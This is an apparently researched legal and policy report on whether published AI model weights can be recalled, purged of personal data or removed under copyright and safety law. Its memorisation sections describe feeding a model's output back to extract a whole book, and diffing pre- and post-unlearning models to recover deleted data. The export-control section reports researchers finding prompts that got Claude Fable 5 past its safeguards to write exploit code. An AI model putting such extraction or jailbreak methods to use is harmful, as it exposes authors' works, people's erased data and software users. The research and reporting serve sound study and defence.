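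Derivatives need tracing as well. In November 2025, CNIL launched a tool that shows which models on Hugging Face descend from a given original, so that people can look for other models that may have retained the same personal data. CNIL announced in August 2026 that it would update the tool weekly and that an unlimited search takes about twenty seconds on average (*AI*, 2026). The tool relies on public information, so it cannot find private copies and may miss a derivative whose maker does not name the original. Descent from the original also does not prove that a derivative has kept the data, so someone would still have to test it.

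CNIL asks developers to supply an updated version after retraining and, if necessary, to require users by contract to use only a regularly updated version. It also asks developers to encourage holders of earlier versions to delete or replace them. CNIL suggests that the licence for a published model could require users to act on people's requests, though such a clause may not bind someone who obtains the model third-hand.

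Notifying people of an erasure and publishing a corrected model can make the erased data easier to find. If a notice names the person, everyone who holds the old model learns whose data to look for. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues also showed, in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), that an attacker who can compare a model from before and after retraining can extract the deleted data more successfully than from one version alone, sometimes twice as successfully. A company that hosts a model can withdraw the old version when it introduces the new one, but after a public release, anyone who kept the old file can make the comparison. Notices should therefore avoid identifying the person, and developers may do better to combine many erasures in one update than to publish a new version for each.

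CNIL has not settled how this applies to open models. In July 2024 it consulted on a draft, *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024), that would have let developers count the benefits of openness in favour of their legitimate interests if they adopted safeguards. LexBlog, a legal news site, listed the safeguards as transparency, restrictive licences, data security and measures to help people exercise their rights. In response to the comments, CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) announced a new document on open-source release. CNIL also planned to issue recommendations on the responsibilities of developers and later users in the second half of 2025. In January 2026 it still described its guidance on dividing those responsibilities as forthcoming, and its agenda for the year included clarifying how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's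 *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

### Ordering a developer to delete a model

Data protection authorities can act without waiting for an individual request. The EDPB says that if a developer has trained a model unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase the data concerned. If erasing part of the training set is not possible, they can order the developer to delete the whole set, the model or both.

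Any such order must be proportionate. Authorities can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Deletion is easier to justify if the developer built the model largely from unlawfully obtained medical records than if the model has memorised one address.

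Once a model's weights are published, an order to the developer covers only the developer's own copy. Authorities could also issue orders to companies that use the model within their jurisdiction, but each order would require its own assessment. They can protect people far more fully by acting before release, when a temporary restriction on the developer still covers every copy.

A developer that trained a model unlawfully may also escape some of the consequences by making the model anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR would then no longer apply to the model's operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. The developer could still face penalties for the training, and would need evidence that the model is anonymous. For published weights, that evidence would have to cover attacks by people with full access to them.

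### The dispute over Meta's Llama models

Meta announced in 2025 that it would train AI on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, starting on 27 May. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis instead of asking for consent, and gave people a form to object. The privacy organisation noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May.

noyb argued that Meta would probably be unable to honour rights to erasure, correction and access once data was in an AI system. Because Meta offered Llama for anyone to download, it could "hardly call back or update a model once it is published". noyb also objected that Meta would honour objections only if people made them before training began. It wanted Meta to ask for consent, and estimated that agreement from 10% of users would provide enough data to learn European languages. If a court found the training unlawful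 and Meta had mixed EU data with other data, noyb said, Meta would have to delete the entire model.

Meta replied that noyb was wrong on the facts and the law, and that users had a clear way to object. Its reply addressed whether it could lawfully begin training on their data, but offered no method for erasing a person's data from copies of Llama that other people held.

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction against Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. After a preliminary examination, it found that Meta was pursuing a legitimate purpose and could not achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means. It accepted that training required large amounts of data, which Meta could not fully anonymise.

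When weighing Meta's interests against those of its users, the court noted that Meta would use only public data that search engines could also find. Meta had told users about its plans, and they could object or make their posts private. Meta had also promised to leave out direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. The court concluded that these safeguards reduced the effect on users enough for Meta's interests to prevail.

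The court rejected the view that Meta needed consent, but its decision does not show that people can have their data erased from Llama. The court was deciding whether to stop training that had not yet begun, and it examined the case only to the limited extent that urgent proceedings allow. The safeguards it relied on also mostly take effect before release. Removing a name from a post makes memorisation less harmful, and an early objection keeps a user's own posts out of the training set. Neither safeguard helps someone who later discovers that the model can repeat a friend's post about them.

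noyb's point about recall therefore remains a serious one, though it does not by itself make training unlawful. If a developer plans to publish a model, it knows in advance that objections made afterwards will have little effect on existing copies. That seems a good reason to give people more time to object beforehand. The EDPB lists a waiting period between collecting data and using it among the possible safeguards, along with an unconditional right to opt out.

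### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and offered the same model through its app and website. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the company collected, where it came from and whether it was stored in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to immediately restrict its processing of Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

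The order applied to the service, so people could still download R1 from Hugging Face and run it on their own machines. Someone who runs R1 locally does not send their conversations to DeepSeek, which avoids the transfers of user data that worried the Garante. But restricting the chatbot could not remove any personal data that R1 had memorised. To address that, an authority would have to establish that the weights contained personal data, and then approach hosts and companies using the model as well as DeepSeek.

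### How the Digital Omnibus would change the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would make the definition of personal data depend more explicitly on who holds the information. Data would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. A company using a downloaded model might then argue that it had no realistic way to extract anyone's data. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject this change because they thought it would narrow the definition too far.

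The proposal would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. People would no longer have to give reasons related to their own situation, so it would be easier to object before training. However, the proposal would not give developers a new way to act on objections after release.

Another amendment deals with sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in a training set or model despite efforts to keep it out. A developer that finds such data would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in outputs or becoming available to third parties. A company that hosts its model could try to comply by filtering outputs, but a developer that has published the weights has already made any such data in them available to third parties.

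## Can copyright owners have a released model taken down or destroyed?

Copyright owners may be able to have a released model removed from well-known sites and from a defendant's own computers, but not from the computers of people they haven't notified or sued. Takedown notices and destruction orders work best if the law treats a file of weights as a copy of the owner's work, and courts in Munich and London have disagreed on whether it is one.

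### Are the weights a copy of the work?

A copyright owner has a much stronger case for having a published model file removed if the weights contain the work, because every download then passes on a copy. Unlicensed copying during training or in the model's answers does not by itself make the file unlawful.

The Munich Regional Court found such a copy in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which licenses music for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, because ChatGPT repeated large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests.

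The court concluded that such long and close matches could not be a coincidence, so the model had to contain the lyrics. Copyright in Germany and the EU covers reproduction in any technical form, including compressed files and thumbnails. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court thought it was enough for a reproduction that suitable tools could make the work perceptible again with some probability. By that reasoning, storing lyrics in weights is in principle the same as storing them on a hard drive.

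The EU's text and data mining exception lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has reserved that right. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to the assembly of training data but not to the training itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

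GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno did not dispute that it had trained version 3 of its model on the six songs in the case, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that relatively simple prompts made the model reproduce the songs, and that the court again treated memorisation as reproduction. Suno had trained the model in the United States, so the court applied American law to the training and decided that the fair use doctrine, which permits some unlicensed copying, did not cover it. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* appeared in August. Because the same chamber decided both cases, the second ruling does not independently support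 the first.

The English High Court reached the opposite result on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the weights available there. Getty argued that creating the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

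In the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be an electronic file. But she held that it must be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal, calling this "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was taking its argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

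| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, hosted | Suno v3, hosted | Stable Diffusion, open-weight |
| Works | Lyrics by nine authors | Six songs | Photographs |
| Basis of the claim about the weights | Memorisation, shown by close matches in the outputs | Memorisation, shown by close matches in the outputs | Unlicensed copying during training |
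| Are the weights a copy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status | Appeal pending | Not yet enforceable in August 2026 | Getty has permission to appeal |

The GEMA and Getty rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed the court recognisable lyrics and songs that the models had produced, whereas Getty's remaining claim did not depend on the weights containing any particular photograph. Stable Diffusion can memorise images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports recovering about 100 training images from it after testing 350,000 of the most duplicated ones. The owner of one of those 100 images could bring a different case from Getty's in the English courts.

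If Getty wins its appeal, however, the effect could go well beyond the Munich rulings. Weights could then count as an infringing copy because of how the developer made them, even if nobody could extract a picture from them. Owners would need to prove only that training had copied their work, which is far easier than proving that the model memorised it.

The EU's Court of Justice may leave the matter open for now. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended on 3 November 2026 that it reject the two questions about training as inadmissible. He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on the articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discussed training anyway, but warned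 that some of his views on it were provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He thinks the data mining exception usually covers training, as long as the developer avoids obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). His view is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's, but the Court of Justice does not have to follow his advice.

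American courts have not settled the question either. In August 2024, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in California let a group of artists pursue their claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue.

### How much of a book can a model contain?

Evidence about a particular work matters in all these disputes except Getty's. The most detailed evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone can test them directly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training.

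The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, given everything before it:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

*P*, the probability that the model produces the whole passage, is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if *P* was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in 1,000. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book and measured how much of the text fell within at least one extractable passage.

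To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training ended, and on Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Almost nothing passed the threshold except standard copyright notices and widely repeated quotations. A high score is therefore good evidence of memorisation, although a low score does not rule it out. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

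Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of the Harry Potter book each of three models could reproduce at stricter thresholds.

| Model | Share extractable at *P* ≥ 1% | At *P* ≥ 10% | At *P* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
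| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All three had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it a model retains. Size explains only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Developers can reduce memorisation by, for example, removing duplicates from the training data.

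Extracting a book in 50-token pieces is an impractical way to read it, because the user would already need half the text. The researchers therefore tried to recover all of *Harry Potter* at once. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly fed its output back to it, adding only a chapter heading whenever it stopped. With about 100 lines of ordinary code, they obtained a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

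Half of the 200 books were a random sample, but the researchers chose the others deliberately, including famous titles they expected models to have memorised. The results therefore do not show what share of all books a typical model has memorised. On average, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But copyright cases concern particular works, and a model with a low average can still have stored a particular book in full.

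This puts authors in very different positions. Richard Kadrey sued Meta over its use of books for training, but no model yielded as much as 0.4% of his novel *Sandman Slim*. He would struggle to show that Llama's weights contain it, while the owner of *Harry Potter* would have strong evidence. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which one lawsuit represents thousands of authors, are a poor way to bring claims about memorisation.

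They also point out that if the weights are a copy of *Harry Potter*, a million downloads of the model could be a million distributions of the book. The damages would not automatically multiply by a million, because American law sets "statutory damages" for each work, not for each download. An owner can choose these damages, up to $150,000 per work, without proving a loss. A developer's risk therefore depends mainly on how many books the model has memorised.

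Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones. They note that many people are unlikely to use a model to pirate a book when there are much easier ways to do it. But publishing weights gives each recipient the stored text and the means of extracting it, while a company that hosts the same model can block the output. That difference could reasonably affect the remedy, even if it does not decide whether a copy exists.

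### How does a takedown notice work?

Suppose a novelist discovers that a model on Hugging Face can reproduce most of her book. She can ask for the model's removal without going to court. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act protects hosts from damages for what their users upload, but only if they meet certain conditions, including removing material promptly after receiving a valid notice.

The novelist or someone she has authorised must send the notice to the host's designated agent. The notice must identify her book, give the location of the offending file, and include her contact details and signature. She must state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She must also confirm that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she has authority to act. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use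 first. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that a file infringes copyright can be liable for the resulting harm.

Hugging Face could remove the file, tell the uploader and keep its legal protection without determining whether the copyright owner was right. If it refused and the owner sued, it would have to defend itself without that protection. Hosts therefore have a strong reason to remove files even when the legal claim is uncertain.

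The uploader can respond with a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake. They must give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, which may deter people who publish anonymously. The host passes the counter-notice on to the novelist. To keep its protection from the uploader's claims, the host must restore the file between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless she files a lawsuit to stop the uploader. A contested notice may therefore keep a model offline for only two or three weeks.

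In the EU, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. Anyone can send a notice, not just the copyright owner. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and the sender's name and email address, and state that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The host must decide carefully and without undue delay, then inform the sender. If it removes the content, it must also give the uploader its reasons. Larger platforms must offer an internal complaints system, and users can take disputes to an independent body, but the Act sets no deadline for restoring a file.

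A host risks losing its protection under EU law if it knows about illegal content and does not act. A notice establishes that knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That is harder with model weights than with a pirated film, because opening the file shows only numbers. The host would have to run the model and then decide whether to follow the Munich court's view of memorisation. The novelist's notice would be stronger if it included a court ruling on the same model and a short program that reproduces her text, as the researchers could supply for *Harry Potter*.

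A section 512 notice can remove a convenient way to download a model's weights without removing the weights themselves. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub such a notice about a project that helped people download them. The project contained a download script but not the weights, which people were sharing through BitTorrent. Meta was asserting rights in its own model, so the notice did not test whether weights contain other people's works.

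Mirrors need new notices because under both laws a notice should give the material's location, and neither law requires hosts to search everything they store. One notice can list many addresses, but the novelist has to find them first, and uploaders may have renamed the files. Derivatives may need separate evidence, because compression or further training can change how much of her book a model reproduces. American hosts must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and closing an account can remove a whole collection of copies at once.

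EU law can go further. The 2019 copyright directive requires some large sharing platforms to make best efforts to keep works offline after a notice, but it exempts platforms for developing and sharing open-source software. Whether a site such as Hugging Face qualifies for that exemption is debatable. Courts can also order a host to remove identical copies of content they have already found unlawful, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a defamation case. Such an order would work better against exact mirrors, which a host can find by comparing hashes, than against altered models.

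### What can a court order someone to destroy?

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a court to impound infringing copies while a case is pending and to order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition" as part of its final judgment. The section also covers articles used to make copies, such as moulds and master tapes. A copyright owner could therefore argue that a model's weights are a copy of the work or, failing that, an article used to make copies.

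When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work. Cooper and colleagues compare destroying an infringing model to destroying bootleg DVDs. But a bootleg DVD usually contains little besides the infringing film, whereas Llama 3.1 70B can not only recite *Harry Potter* but also translate letters and write software. Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so a judge could decide that damages or a corrected model would be fairer.

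A destruction order applies to the parties to the case. An injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something, can also bind their employees and others who knowingly act with them. A court could order the developer to delete the weights from its servers and stop distributing them. It could also order a host to block a particular file or close an uploader's account. Thousands of unconnected people who had already downloaded the model would not be parties, so the owner would have to identify and sue them, possibly in many countries.

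Under Article 10 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a court can order an infringer to recall infringing goods from the "channels of commerce", remove them from those channels permanently, or destroy them. These channels consist of distributors and sellers, not customers' homes. For a released model, such an order might require the developer to ask hosts and business customers to delete their copies. The court would also have to consider whether the order was proportionate.

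A court can order a company to change or withdraw a model the company controls, as in the Suno judgment. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court told Suno to stop storing the six songs as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany, with a penalty for each breach. Suno could block German users or replace version 3 with a model that had not memorised the songs. If Suno had published the weights, neither step would have affected downloaded copies.

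### What did Anthropic have to destroy?

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned pirated copies of books, not models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

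The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had obtained from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. It did not require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any models. This fits the ruling, since the judge had found fault with the library but not with the training.

Anthropic could also destroy the files itself, because they were on systems it controlled. A developer that had distributed a pirated dataset to the public could destroy only its own copy.

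### Why can payment replace removal?

Copying a song without permission is unlawful because the owner has the right to decide who may copy it. The owner can give permission, and can also agree not to sue over past copying. A licence can therefore make it lawful to keep distributing a model without changing its weights. If the licence also covers people who have already downloaded the model, nobody has to find their copies.

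Many owners would rather be paid than have a model removed. In September 2024 GEMA proposed a licence under which AI music companies would pay 30% of their net income. Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025 and agreed to license its music for new models, and Suno said it would retire its existing models when the new ones launched. Suno could promise this because it hosts its models. An open-weight developer could promise only to stop supplying the old version, so an owner might ask for a higher price to cover continued use of copies already downloaded.

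Courts can sometimes order payment instead of removal. The 2004 EU directive lets member states allow this when the infringer did not act deliberately or negligently, removal would cause disproportionate harm, and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. Developers that knowingly used pirate libraries would struggle to meet the first condition.

Which claims a deal settles depends on its terms. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes an agreement that Getty announced in June 2026 for the display of its images. Permission to display images in a chatbot does not by itself settle claims about earlier training. The Anthropic settlement covers past conduct involving the listed books but leaves authors free to sue over a model's outputs.

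In a deal covering a released model, the copyright owner would have to settle past claims against the developer and permit hosts, users and makers of derivatives to keep copying the weights. The owner could still forbid anyone to extract and publish the work. The deal would bind only the owners who signed it. If a model has memorised 500 books and 499 are licensed, the owner of the last one can still object. A single work can also have several owners, and in *Davis v. Blige* (2007) a US appeals court held that one co-owner of a song could not retroactively sign away the other's claim.

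### What risks remain for hosts and users?

A developer's settlement protects others only if its terms cover them. A host that has received a valid notice can no longer rely on the developer's assurances alone, because its own protection from liability may depend on acting on the notice. Each new upload can also create a new claim, so the three-year US time limit for copyright lawsuits may have expired for the original release but not for a mirror that someone posted last month.

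Companies that use a model face more risk than people who run it privately. They are easier to identify, and their customers may receive text the model has memorised. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting its argument that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. A company that builds a downloaded model into its own chatbot could similarly be held responsible for the chatbot's answers, even though it had no part in training the model.

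Downloading a model for personal use could also infringe copyright in the EU if its weights contain an unlicensed book. The Court of Justice decided in *ACI Adam* (2014) that EU countries cannot extend their private copying exceptions to copies made from unlawful sources. English law is more lenient on this point, because its rules against importing and possessing infringing copies mainly concern business use and apply only if the person knew or had reason to believe the copy was infringing.

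A business using a model can reduce the risk of claims about its outputs by testing whether it reproduces well-known works and filtering its answers. But under the Munich court's reasoning, the copy in the weights would still be an infringement even if no customer ever saw it, so the business would need a licence, a legal exception or a different model.

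## How do AI safety laws treat a model that cannot be recalled?

A government can have a hosted model switched off within hours. After a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can still restrict the hosts, cloud companies and businesses within their reach, but none of the main American, European or Chinese rules provides a way to disable copies held by private users. Safety law can therefore do the most before a release. Yet several of these rules impose lighter duties on developers that publish their weights, or do not cover them at all.

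### Two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

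On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic exported two of its models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw. But no customer held a copy of either model, so Anthropic only had to stop answering requests to withdraw them.

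Within days of the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model on one widely used index. Sources disagree about the date. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, give 13 June and call the release a response to the order. GMT8 Press' *GLM-5.2 is online and open source today* (2026) carries the date 17 June, perhaps because of the time difference between China and California. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that Z.ai gave the model to subscribers to its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, four days after the order. This account best explains the conflict.

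Z.ai can't have built the model in response to the order, since training one of that size takes far longer than four days. The order could have affected the timing and marketing, and Z.ai did emphasise that its licence had no geographical restrictions.

The American order ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious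 flaws.

Z.ai could not offer the same remedy for GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights could run them without a classifier. The government's order also did not address similar abilities in other models. When Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, all eight could produce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese series known for open weights. These were the developer's own tests, and they covered one technique rather than everything Fable could do. Four members of the US House of Representatives had already asked whether open-weight models with the same capability remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

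### Why export rules exclude published weights

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations, which allow it to tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. The Anthropic order applied to every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes as unprecedented.

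Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The law firm doubts that either clearly covers a hosted model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department might not already have had it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to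 (S&P Global, 2026).

A foreigner who downloads published weights plainly receives a file, but US export regulations generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, under classification 4E091. The rule left out open-weight models because nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a powerful open release could free some closed models from control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it.

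The United States had also placed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. Anyone who wants to send controlled American technology to a company on that list needs a licence. The listing may make it harder for Z.ai to get chips, but it does not stop Americans from downloading what Z.ai publishes.

An export order can come too late to recall digital files. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its designs for a 3D-printed gun. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained on file-sharing sites.

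### Where export control can still work

Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most effective chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights. The US Commerce Department could try to require American companies to obtain a licence before sending weights abroad, which in practice would include posting them on a public website. It is uncertain whether this would be constitutional. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges found that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated freedom of speech, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing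 system include free-speech protections.

After a model is published, the government can put pressure on the companies that distribute or host it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. This argument largely holds for businesses. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, so holding it in memory at full precision would take 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would rather rent access. Willison found nine companies selling it through a single marketplace, and a government could order the American ones to stop.

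But MacCarthy's claim is too strong for determined users. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's download page, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese host outside American jurisdiction, and offers a compressed version that needs about half the memory. A ban on intermediaries would also not affect people who already have a model small enough to run at home. MacCarthy sees foreign facilities and companies as the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China to address it.

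### What "recall" means in the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to "request" that the provider (normally the developer) of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding. If a provider fails to comply with a request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

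The EU AI Act's definitions narrow the power to recall a model. The Act defines recall and withdrawal for an AI *system*, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, but not separately for a *model*. If the same definitions were applied to models by analogy, a recall would cover only copies made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It would therefore cover a hospital's copy of a model but not an enthusiast's.

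The definition of recall uses the words "aiming to achieve", so recall depends on the developer's effort rather than its results. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore comply with a recall request even if many copies survived, provided it had taken the steps the Commission required.

No published decision yet says what those steps would be for an open-weight model. The Commission could plausibly require a developer to

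- delete the weights from its own pages and stop offering the model through its own service;
- ask hosts to remove copies, and give them the hashes of the original files;
- tell business customers, registered downloaders and the known makers of derivatives to stop using the model;
- publish a warning and, if it can correct the fault, a safer version.

The first two steps amount to withdrawal and takedown. Only the third targets copies already in use, and it depends on the holders' cooperation. The Commission could fine a developer that refused to send the notices, but it would struggle to justify a fine for failing to disable copies on other people's computers, because EU law requires sanctions to be proportionate and the developer would have no means of complying.

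It is unclear how the Act treats hosts in such a recall. It defines a "distributor" as a company that makes an AI *system* available in the EU, and a site that stores model files may not fit that definition. The Commission might instead have to use the Digital Services Act and show that the files are illegal content.

Authorities have stronger legal powers over companies that build products on the model. If the product is a "high-risk" system, such as software for selecting job applicants, Article 20 requires the company to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules, and national authorities can order the company to do so. A dangerous open-weight model could thus disappear from regulated products across Europe, one company at a time, while anonymous users kept running it.

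### When the EU's powers begin

Many of the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once the provider first makes a model available in the EU. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, the Commission can request a recall only once a full recall is no longer possible. If the developer starts with a hosted service, as GLM-5.2's developer did for three days before publishing the weights, the Commission can request restrictions while the developer still holds the only copy.

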